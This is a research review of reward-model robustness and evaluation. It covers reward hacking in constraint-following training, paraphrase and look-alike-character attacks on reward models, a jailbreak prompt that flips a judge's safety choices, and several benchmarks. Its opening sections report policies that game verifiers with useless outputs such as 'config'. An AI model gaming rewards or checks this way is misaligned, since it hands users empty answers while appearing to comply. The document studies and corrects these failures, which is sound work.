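A response can meet every constraint and still be useless. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the quality of the responses similar, but checking constraints more accurately doesn't solve it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three language models rated its answer to a plain request at 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This response passed the verifier, but its average rating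 was 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues found the same tradeoff among leading models on IFBench. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. This was also true in each of three pairs of OLMo 3 models, where the version with further reinforcement learning, including verifier rewards for constraints, met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. That training also covered other tasks, so this comparison alone can't show that the verifier rewards were responsible.

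To test this more directly, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without extended reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints a response met. On average, the models' compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9% of IFBench prompts, but the quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

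Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because depth counts toward the rating and a tight constraint can leave little room for it. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy had complied before training. On one such prompt, the policy had to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a sound explanation that met the constraint, but after training its entire response was "config".

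*LIFT* (2026) also objects that constraint checks don't test whether a response has done the task. It therefore attaches constraints to particular sections of the response and checks the required content along with the format. It reports that training with a reward based on these checks is less prone to reward hacking than training on the constraints in IFTrain, a common training set.

### Rewarding the answer as well

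Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF that needs neither a judge nor a list of required content. They start from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a term that does not depend on y

The first term on the right is high if the response meets the constraints, and a verifier can replace it. The second term is high if the response is a likely reply to the request alone, and the verifier's reward omits it. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation, but that doesn't lower the verifier's reward.

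Adding this likelihood directly to the reward fails because repetitive text is also very likely. CALIF instead sets a lower and an upper limit on it for each prompt. Before training, the policy answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without. Each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the request, becomes one limit. The answer written with the constraints normally sets the lower limit.

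During training, a response that scores below the lower limit gets only the verifier's reward. A response between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above the upper limit gets nothing. The example below uses invented scores, limits of −1.5 and −0.9, and a single constraint.

| Response | Average log-probability | Verifier | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
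| One word, meets the constraint | −6.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full answer, meets the constraint | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Repetitive text, meets the constraint | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Full answer, breaks the constraint | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

With CALIF, the five policies complied on 34.6% of IFBench prompts on average, and their quality rating was 4.59, slightly higher than before training. Compliance rose less than half as much as it had with the verifier's reward alone. Yoon and colleagues also tested the policies on three other benchmarks that check both constraints and content. CALIF improved on the original policies in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the verifier's reward alone.

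Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B show that CALIF needs both limits.

| Reward | Complied (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

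The policy goes back to very short answers if the lower limit is removed, and its answers become longer and worse if the upper one is. Strengthening the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy does not replace these limits. When Yoon and colleagues raised that penalty until quality returned to 3.98, compliance was only 23.0%.

In the invented example, CALIF still gives the one-word response 1.0 and gives nothing to the full answer that breaks the constraint. The bonus can favour a real answer only if the policy sometimes writes one that also meets the constraint. With the hardest constraints, the policy may almost never write such an answer, in which case CALIF still rewards the useless response.

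A developer could also use a judge to decide which compliant responses earn the bonus. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. For Tülu 3 8B, quality was higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but compliance was lower (26.9% against 29.8%). The quality comparison somewhat favours the judge, because its rating instructions during training were the same as those GPT-5.6 Sol used in the final test.

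## Do reward models' choices survive rewording that changes nothing?

Reward models often change their choices when text is reworded without changing its meaning. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of seven leading 2024 reward models by 8 to 16 points. In 2026, researchers searched for paraphrases that would reverse a newer model's correct choices and found them for 41% of those choices. Training can make reward models more stable, but one of the main methods also makes them less accurate on the original wording.

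Test builders often make the wrong answer by editing the right one, so a reward model that penalised any edit would pass a test for small errors. Scoring a harmless edit as well would reveal such a model. In the careful sky answer, changing "shorter" to "longer" makes the sentence false, while changing "more than" to "more strongly than" leaves it true. The drops in score shown below are invented.

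| Reward model | Drop after the false edit | Drop after the harmless edit | Small-error test | Rewording test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the content | 1.5 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Penalises any edit | 1.2 | 1.2 | Pass | Fail |
| Ignores small edits | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass |

A rewording test is just as weak on its own, because a model that ignores the prompt gets a perfect ranking consistency score in *RMGAP*. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes vision-language reward models that are accurate on average but change their verdict when the instruction is replaced with an equivalent one, and others that give the same wrong verdict under every wording.

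### Twenty-eight changes to RewardBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Nine changes use fixed templates, such as extra quotation marks. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and machine translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, maths or safety. They tested seven scalar models and three generative judges, all among the best on RewardBench in December 2024.

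The table gives pairwise accuracy before and after eight of the changes, for two scalar models and a 70-billion-parameter judge.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| Right response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 95 → 81 |
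| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 92 → 82 |
| Neighbouring-key typing errors in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 92 → 90 |
| Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "e" | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 92 → 59 |
| Code with shorter names and no spare spaces | 93 → 91 | 86 → 85 | 99 → 96 |
| Formats of the final maths answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" on each line of right code, "# good" on wrong code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 99 → 42 |

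How noticeable a change is to a reader is a poor predictor of how much it hurts a reward model's performance. Adding twenty quotation marks makes almost no difference, but these models drop 24 to 33 points when letters are replaced with look-alikes that a reader can't tell from the originals. This is probably because a Cyrillic "e" has a different character code from a Latin one, so the model receives unfamiliar tokens.

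In RewardBench's maths problems, a typeset box marks the right solutions. Wu and colleagues tested whether the models rely on this box by swapping the formats, so that the wrong solutions had it instead. The right solutions' scores fell and the wrong ones' rose, because the models had partly learned to reward the box. The undetermined constant can't explain these changes, since the prompt stayed the same.

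### Accuracy below chance

Accuracy well below 50% means that something in the altered text is steering the model towards the wrong response.

With the "good" and "bad" comments, eight of the ten models fell below 50% accuracy, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B dropped from 96% to 10%. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, most models lost little or no accuracy, so the contrast between the two words caused the drop. In another test, Wu and colleagues appended the wrong program to the right one and the right program to the wrong one. The added code never runs because it comes after a return statement, but seven models still fell below 50%, and the lowest scored 13%.

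Rewording can also change generative judges' choices. Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B normally preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 91% of the safety pairs, but this fell to 8% under one well-known jailbreak prompt. Under the same prompt, the rate for the scalar model QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 82% to 90%.

The change in accuracy also understates how many choices change, because reversals in opposite directions cancel:

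loss of accuracy = share of choices that turn wrong − share that turn right

QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers added meaningless strings such as "and true is true" to the prompt and responses. At least 12% of its choices must have changed, which a tester looking only for drops in accuracy would miss. The rankings also shifted, and the scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place among the seven after 18 of the 28 changes.

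### Changes that may alter the meaning after all

Some of the losses come from flawed rewording rather than from the models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the everyday-noise changes may not preserve meaning perfectly. Converting text to speech and back turned the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Deleting a random word could remove a "not". A paraphrase may break a word limit or use a forbidden letter, and the researchers checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand.

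A few of the template changes may also affect what score a response deserves. If a user tells the model to ignore a passage and the response repeats it word for word, a lower score could be reasonable. A correct program with "bad" on every line still runs, but a programmer might reasonably trust it less. Another change encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places, but the printed example wrongly describes this as a shift of thirteen. One model's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% under that change, and the error may have contributed.

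The tests with look-alike characters and swapped maths formats are better evidence of a real fault, because neither change alters what a reader would understand. The Skywork scalar model lost 31 points on one and 22 on the other.

### Searching for a reversal

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took pairs that a model had ranked correctly and searched for small changes that would reverse the model's choice. The table gives results on 2,312 pairs from Anthropic HH, a set of human preferences about harmful and harmless replies.

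| Reward model | Ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed by paraphrase | Of these, reversed by an added remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These figures measure how often a search finds a rewording that reverses the reward model's choice, and ordinary rewording would reverse fewer choices. They still matter for reinforcement learning, because training a policy to raise its reward score is also a kind of search.

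A model that ranks only 53% to 64% of pairs correctly probably made many of its original choices by small margins, and such choices are easy to reverse. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, paraphrases reversed 63.1% of the larger Skywork model's correct choices, but it had ranked only 28.4% of the pairs correctly. The researchers had labelled generated answers as worse if they differed too much from a reference answer, and this method can penalise a true answer for using different words.

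The changes are not all harmless either. Some of the added remarks are warnings that the response may mislead, and a reader could fairly prefer a response without such a warning. Even a paraphrase printed as an example makes a reply to someone who drinks heavily sound more flippant.

### Detecting and repairing reversals

To find what goes wrong inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's internal representation into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier on these features to distinguish the original pairs from pairs with changes that reversed the model's choice. For paraphrases of the HH pairs, it was right 92% to 95% of the time. Classifiers trained on the ordinary internal representation were right only 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

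Part of this success comes from detecting the writing style of the language model that wrote the paraphrases. When a different model wrote them, accuracy for the larger Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%.

The researchers then tried two repairs that leave the reward model's weights unchanged. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the score, based on all the features. The table gives results for the larger Skywork model, with repairs fitted to paraphrases of the HH pairs.

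| Measure | No repair | Feature steering | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed choices restored | 0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Original pairs still ranked correctly | 100% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 80.8 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 61.2 | 40.0 | 58.8 |

Feature steering restores more choices, but it makes the model much worse at detecting broken constraints. The model's score on Precise Instruction Following falls by 21 points, or 34 of the 160 prompts. Some of the suppressed features evidently also help it detect real differences. Residual correction avoids most of this damage but leaves about four in five of the reversals in place. It works much better against added remarks, restoring 81.3% of the choices.

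### Giving paraphrases similar scores

Developers can also try to train the instability out. Wu and colleagues start with responses that people have rated. A language model paraphrases each response, and the reward model learns to reproduce the rating while giving the two versions similar scores:

penalty = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

Suppose the rating is 3. If the model scores the original 3 and the paraphrase 2, the penalty is 0 + 10 = 10. If it scores both 2.5, the penalty is only 0.25. The model is therefore penalized less for being slightly wrong about both versions than for scoring one correctly and the other a full point lower. The second term would also be zero for a model that gave every response the same score, so a model can become more stable by becoming less sensitive to differences between responses.

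We can check for this by looking at accuracy on the original and altered pairs separately. The drop in accuracy from the 28 changes shrinks if accuracy on the altered pairs rises, but also if accuracy on the original pairs falls.

| RewardBench section | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, paraphrase training | Change on original pairs | Change on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 7.9 | −3.1 | +4.3 |
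| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 8.7 | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 5.8 | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 15.8 | −1.7 | +3.2 |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy from the original to the altered pairs roughly halves, but more than half of that improvement comes from accuracy on the original pairs falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. Many of these pairs depend on a slight difference in instruction, so we would expect this fall if the model had become less sensitive to small differences. On Safety, accuracy falls on both the original and the altered pairs.

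Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the altered pairs a better measure of quality, because shortcuts such as the typeset box can inflate the original score. By that measure, the method helps in three of the four sections. It also protects against changes that were not in the training data. Oddly, it hardly helps with paraphrases themselves on Chat Hard, where the drop in accuracy shrinks only from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

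The paraphrase-trained reward model was more stable and also chose better answers. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared answers chosen using each of the two reward models, those from the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of the time. This comparison measured general quality, so it doesn't show whether more small errors got through.

### Teaching which differences matter

Paraphrase training tells a reward model only what to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add examples of what to notice. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

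1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of these qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response.
3. The researchers place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these along with the original data.

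The tied answers differ by more than harmless rewording. For example, two answers about photosynthesis, one polished and one plain, are equally useless to someone asking about train tickets. In the earlier split of the score, h is low for both, so the tie label pushes their prompt-free parts, f, closer together. The model learns not to score an irrelevant answer higher for its polish.

This doesn't seem to make the model worse at detecting subtle differences. Srivastava and colleagues trained three base models in two forms, one that compares answers directly and one that scores each separately. In all six cases, Crome was 7 to 17 points more accurate on Chat Hard than ordinary training. But RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, beat Crome on Chat Hard in three of the six.

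The gain in stability is smaller than the gain in accuracy. The researchers rebuilt reWordBench because it was not yet public, and used 23 changes. The figures below are for one base model, with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT writing the new answers.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

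On the altered pairs, reward models trained with Crome are almost 8 points more accurate than those trained the ordinary way, but they already have more than half of that lead on the original pairs. Their accuracy still falls by about 17 points when the wording changes.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that are closer to harmless edits. In one version, a language model rewrites the worse answer so that its content matches the better answer's but its style stays the same. This version gave the best results on reWordBench, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Plain paraphrases were another option, but the researchers note that these can change the content by accident, in which case a tie label would train the model to ignore a real difference.

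### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited answers only to find out which training pairs the model is ranking by style, and don't train the model on them. Before training, a program makes copies of each chosen response with changes to formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. For maths and code, a copy must keep details such as the numbers.

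During training, the method compares the margin for the original pair with the margin when a copy replaces the chosen response. A pair's sensitivity is the average size of the change in margin, plus a penalty if any copies score below the rejected response. The pair's weight in training is:

weight = 1 − sensitivity, but never less than 0.1

If removing the bold type lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.2, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the margin drops to 0.4, the sensitivity is 1.1 and the weight is 0.1. The model learns little from that pair because its style seems to account for most of the margin.

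The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on the same data with and without this weighting, then tested them on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Hard comparisons, style favors the incorrect response.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

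Normal accuracy rose by 3.8 and 1.4 points with DynaCF. Style gives little help there, so accuracy should have fallen if DynaCF had made the models worse at judging quality. The results also depend on when the weights are computed. When the researchers computed them once, before training, the smaller model's Hard score was 38.5, lower than with no weighting. An untrained model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights are supposed to counter.

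Instructions about format remain a risk. Removing bullet points changes only the style under most prompts, but it breaks the instruction if the user asked for bullet points. The margin should then fall, and DynaCF would give less weight to a pair that teaches the model to follow the instruction. Liu and colleagues report only overall and Safety scores in their main results for RewardBench 2, so we can't tell from those whether Precise Instruction Following suffered.

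## Which kinds of prompt expose the most failures?

Prompts with explicit requirements expose the most failures on RewardBench 2. All 21 of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list score lowest on this subset. Maths and code expose many failures in scalar reward models, although the best judges now do well on maths. Models also do poorly when the best answer depends on a particular style or person. They do best when choosing between refusing a harmful request and complying with it.

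The table lists each benchmark's kinds of prompt from the lowest score to the highest.

| Benchmark | Model and year of the result | Chance | Scores, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 50 | Code 54.5, Math 60.6, Chat 69.5, Safety 95.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | 25, except Ties | Precise Instruction Following 66.3, Math 77.6, Ties 81.2, Factuality 84.6, Safety 96.7, Focus 98.4 |
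| RewardBench 2 | Hybrid reward, 2026 | 25, except Ties | Precise Instruction Following 71.0, Factuality 79.5, Focus 82.7, Math 88.1, Safety 92.2, Ties 97.3 |
| RMGAP | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 2026 | 50 | Reasoning 65.9, Writing 67.7, Chat 73.1, Safety 73.2 |
| RMGAP | Qwen3-235B-A22B, ranking all four responses, 2026 | 50 | Writing 65.6, Reasoning 70.6, Safety 70.7, Chat 72.2 |

A score of 66 is much better on RewardBench 2 than on RMGAP because the chance levels differ. By the notice-or-guess estimate, a model with that score detects the deciding difference in 55% of RewardBench 2 items and 32% of RMGAP items.

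### Why the orderings disagree

The benchmarks use the same labels for different tests. The scalar model scores lowest on reasoning in RMGAP, at 66%, compared with 73% on both chat and safety. But the responses to RMGAP's maths and coding prompts are all correct and differ only in style, so this score doesn't measure whether the model can find a mathematical error, as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 do.

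Safety has the same problem because the two benchmarks test different things. In RM-Bench, the choice is between refusing and answering. RMGAP leaves out refusals and uses harmless questions that only sound alarming, so its safety items also test style.

*RMGAP* suggests that its reasoning items are hard because a derivation leaves little room for differences in style. That may be part of the reason, but the large judge scores almost 5 points higher than the scalar model on these items, so the scalar model is missing some detectable differences.

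In RM-Bench, style accounts for many of the maths and code failures. Liu and colleagues found that when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the Skywork model chose correctly in only 28.4% of maths comparisons and 30.7% of code comparisons. We calculate from these figures and the overall scores that it averaged 76.7% on the other maths comparisons and 66.4% on the other code comparisons. Its overall maths score of 60.6% is therefore low as much because it prefers elaborate answers as because it fails to spot mistakes.

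The source of the wrong answers also affects how hard they are to detect. The Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 combines mistakes language models made naturally with errors they were told to make. Malik and colleagues tried several versions of the subset and found that the one with only natural mistakes was the hardest. Tests that rely on deliberate errors, such as RM-Bench's Chat items, may therefore overestimate how many natural mistakes a reward model would catch.

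### How the reward model and its training change the order

Skywork V2 gets its second-lowest RewardBench 2 score on Math, but Math is one of the best subsets for the hybrid reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, also does better on Math (89.8) than on Focus (80.5), while Skywork V2 scores 77.6 on Math and 98.4 on Focus. A judge probably does better on Math because it can work through the problem before choosing, while a scalar model has to output its score immediately.

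Training data can change the order just as much. Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, separately and together. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 pairs with preferences from GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. They also trained the 70B version on both. Each column shows the best training run for one combination of model and data.

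| Subset | 8B, Tulu data | 8B, Skywork data | 8B, both | 70B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Math | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Focus | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 |

The model does about equally well on Factuality and Focus when trained on the Tulu data, but scores 30 points lower on Factuality than on Focus when trained on the Skywork data. A developer who sees a low factuality score should therefore check the training data before concluding that factual questions are especially hard.

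The larger model scores 7 to 12 points higher on Factuality, Math and Ties but slightly lower on the other three subsets. Scores for models built on Tulu 3 changed in the same directions with size, and Focus fell from 88.9 to 77.8. Perhaps a larger model stores more facts and methods, which makes it better at identifying correct answers but not at checking whether an answer fits the request. Factors other than size also affect maths scores, since a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

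### Creative writing and long lists of requirements

Reward models are hard to test on creative writing because careful readers can disagree about which text is better. WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares subjective preferences in creative writing across cultures. *RMGAP* uses some of its prompts but criticises it for judging all responses by one fixed standard, even though users want different things.

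In RMGAP, judges that rate each response from 1 to 10 do especially badly on writing prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses correctly in 59% of chat comparisons but only 43% of writing comparisons. *RMGAP* suggests that length may be the cause, since the writing responses average 1,454 tokens and the safety responses 412. Tied ratings, which the benchmark counts as errors, are another possible cause.

Requirements give a tester something more definite to check. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces WEval, a benchmark built from writing requests that people sent to chatbots. The requests are for stories, academic texts and practical documents, with requirements on content, style, format and length.

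DeepSeek-R1 wrote five responses to each request. The prompt for one response included all the requirements, and the prompts for the other four left out one, two, three and four requirements, chosen at random. The reward model then ranks the five responses, and the correct order runs from the fewest requirements removed to the most.

The table gives Kendall's correlation, which IF-RewardBench also uses. If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + correlation) / 2.

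| Ranked by | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy (calculated) | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (calculated) | 0 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 87.7% | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 91.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge | 0.854 | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge | 0.936 | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B scalar model | 0.946 | 97.3% | 78.0% |
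| People | 0.957 | 97.9% | 79.4% |

The Llama version of Skywork V2 had a correlation of only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, compared with 0.754 on WEval. The differences between responses are much larger in WEval. A response generated without a requirement in the prompt will often ignore that requirement completely, while the responses in IF-RewardBench came from models that had been given every constraint. Only four of the ten pairs in each WEval item differ by a single removed requirement. If Skywork V2 made all its errors on those four pairs, it would rank them correctly only 69% of the time.

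The benchmark's correct order is also less certain than IF-RewardBench's preference graph. DeepSeek-R1 may satisfy a requirement by chance even when the request omits it, and a response written without one essential requirement may be worse than one written without two minor ones.

Ren and colleagues trained their own scalar model on pairs made the same way, by removing requirements. Its high score shows that a small scalar model can learn to detect such omissions, but not that it would do equally well on failed attempts to meet a requirement. Even on this test, the larger judge gets slightly more of the rankings exactly right.

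### When the best answer depends on the person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions where the right answer depends on who is asking. For example, two people who ask how to get into opera need different answers if one wants cheap tickets and the other wants to understand the music. Each question comes from a different person and has a list of about five points that this person wants the answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote a chosen response that covers the points and a rejected response that deliberately avoids them.

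| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

Arts and entertainment is the hardest subject for 16 of the 17 general reward models and judges, possibly because people's tastes are harder to predict there. The highest score is Gemini-3-Flash's 75.9% on lifestyle questions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

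These scores do not measure how well a model adapts to a person, because the models received only the question and the responses, with no information about who was asking. Ma and colleagues think the models still beat chance because each person shares some preferences with most people.

General differences in quality may also help a reward model choose correctly. Ma and colleagues report that their checks found no stylistic shortcut that a model could exploit, but human annotators rated the chosen responses as more helpful on average. Depending on the subject, the chosen responses averaged 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. A model could therefore choose correctly in some pairs by picking the more helpful response, without knowing anything about the person. The responses differ much more in how well they suit the person, with ratings of about 4.9 for the chosen responses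 and 1.5 for the rejected ones.

The reward models' accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added ten relevant items from the person's history to the input. They then trained another language model to turn the history into a list of points the person would probably want. With this list, the reward models did about as well as before, and often better.

When given the person's actual list, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, agreed with the human ratings on which response was better in 97.5% of the pairs. Checking responses this different against a known list is therefore easy, and the main difficulty is working out what the person wants. The list served the same purpose as the criteria that helped GPT-4 on LLMBar and the checklists that helped judges on IF-RewardBench.

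### Prompts with many equally good answers

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model invents differences between answers that are equally good. The request to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two conditions:

1. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

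If H and L are the highest and lowest scores among the right answers and W is the highest score among the wrong ones, the conditions are L > W and L − W > H − L. Here are three invented reward models:

| Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | L − W | H − L | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Both |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Only the ranking |
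| 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 | Neither |

The model in the middle row would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But a policy trained with it would gain 0.5 in reward by changing its answer from brown to violet and 3.5 by changing it from violet to red, so training would push the policy harder towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly.

Ties has no stated chance level, but random scores would rarely meet even the first condition. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, they would meet it once in 120 tries. Ties scores are therefore not comparable with scores on the other five subsets.

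The 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork V2 scores 96.6 on Focus but only 67.4 on Ties, so it can reject an answer to the wrong question and still be poor at giving good answers similar scores. Judges that rate each answer separately have an advantage on Ties, because they can give every correct answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1, which leaves no spread among the correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scores only 67.2 on Ties despite this advantage.

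### Patterns that recur across benchmarks

Scalar reward models do well at choosing between refusals and answers on two independently built benchmarks. Safety is the highest-scoring subject for all of the top 20 models on RM-Bench, and most leading scalar models score above 90 on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2. The pattern is less reliable for judges, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.0 on that subset before it was given guidance on what the benchmark counts as correct.

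Models do poorly on explicit constraints in both RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench. WEval is consistent with this, because many of its responses leave out several requirements at once. Maths is harder than safety for scalar models on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, though only RewardBench 2 has separate maths scores here for leading judges.

Benchmarks give conflicting results on code. Code is the lowest-scoring subject for 18 of the 20 best models on RM-Bench, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 54.5 on it. Yet version 0.2 of that model chose the correct program in 93% of the pairs from the first RewardBench, which uses the same set of coding problems. The wrong programs in RewardBench often contain a single small bug, while those in RM-Bench contain GPT-4o's own mistakes and often have the more elaborate style. The difficulty of a coding prompt for a reward model therefore depends on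 the wrong program in the pair, and a developer needs to test the kinds of mistakes that the policy makes.

Other patterns each appear on only one benchmark. Only RMGAP shows judges doing especially badly on writing, but on WEval both general judges rank responses better than the Skywork scalar models do. Only Personalized RewardBench shows arts questions to be difficult, and only RewardBench 2 shows larger models doing better on Ties, though it does so for two model families.

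## Do missed differences harm the models trained on the reward?

Missed differences can harm a trained policy, but a reward model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how much. The score predicts much better how well the reward model will choose among finished answers. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers that reward models chose from sixteen candidates. But in reinforcement learning, reward models that scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies.

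### Why small margins matter more as training proceeds

Early in training, a policy may explain why the sky is blue well on one attempt and badly on the next, so it can still improve a lot with a reward model that can only tell good answers from bad ones. Later, most of the policy's answers are good and similar to one another, so further improvement has to come from smaller differences, such as one wrong wavelength.

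Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a simple model that shows the effect. (This is a different group from the one that built IF-RewardBench.) They treat a reward as the true quality of an answer plus a random error. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the policy's answers to a prompt, and e the standard deviation of the error. Then:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s / e) / π

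expected gain in quality per extra point of reward = s² / (s² + e²)

The table keeps e at 1 and makes the answers more and more alike.

| Spread of true quality, s | Pairwise accuracy | Quality gained per point of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.06 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and its accuracy falls only because the answers are closer together. In the last row, 94% of any gain in reward is error. A benchmark made of clearly different answers measures accuracy on pairs like those in the first row, but the answers compared late in training may be more like those in the last row.

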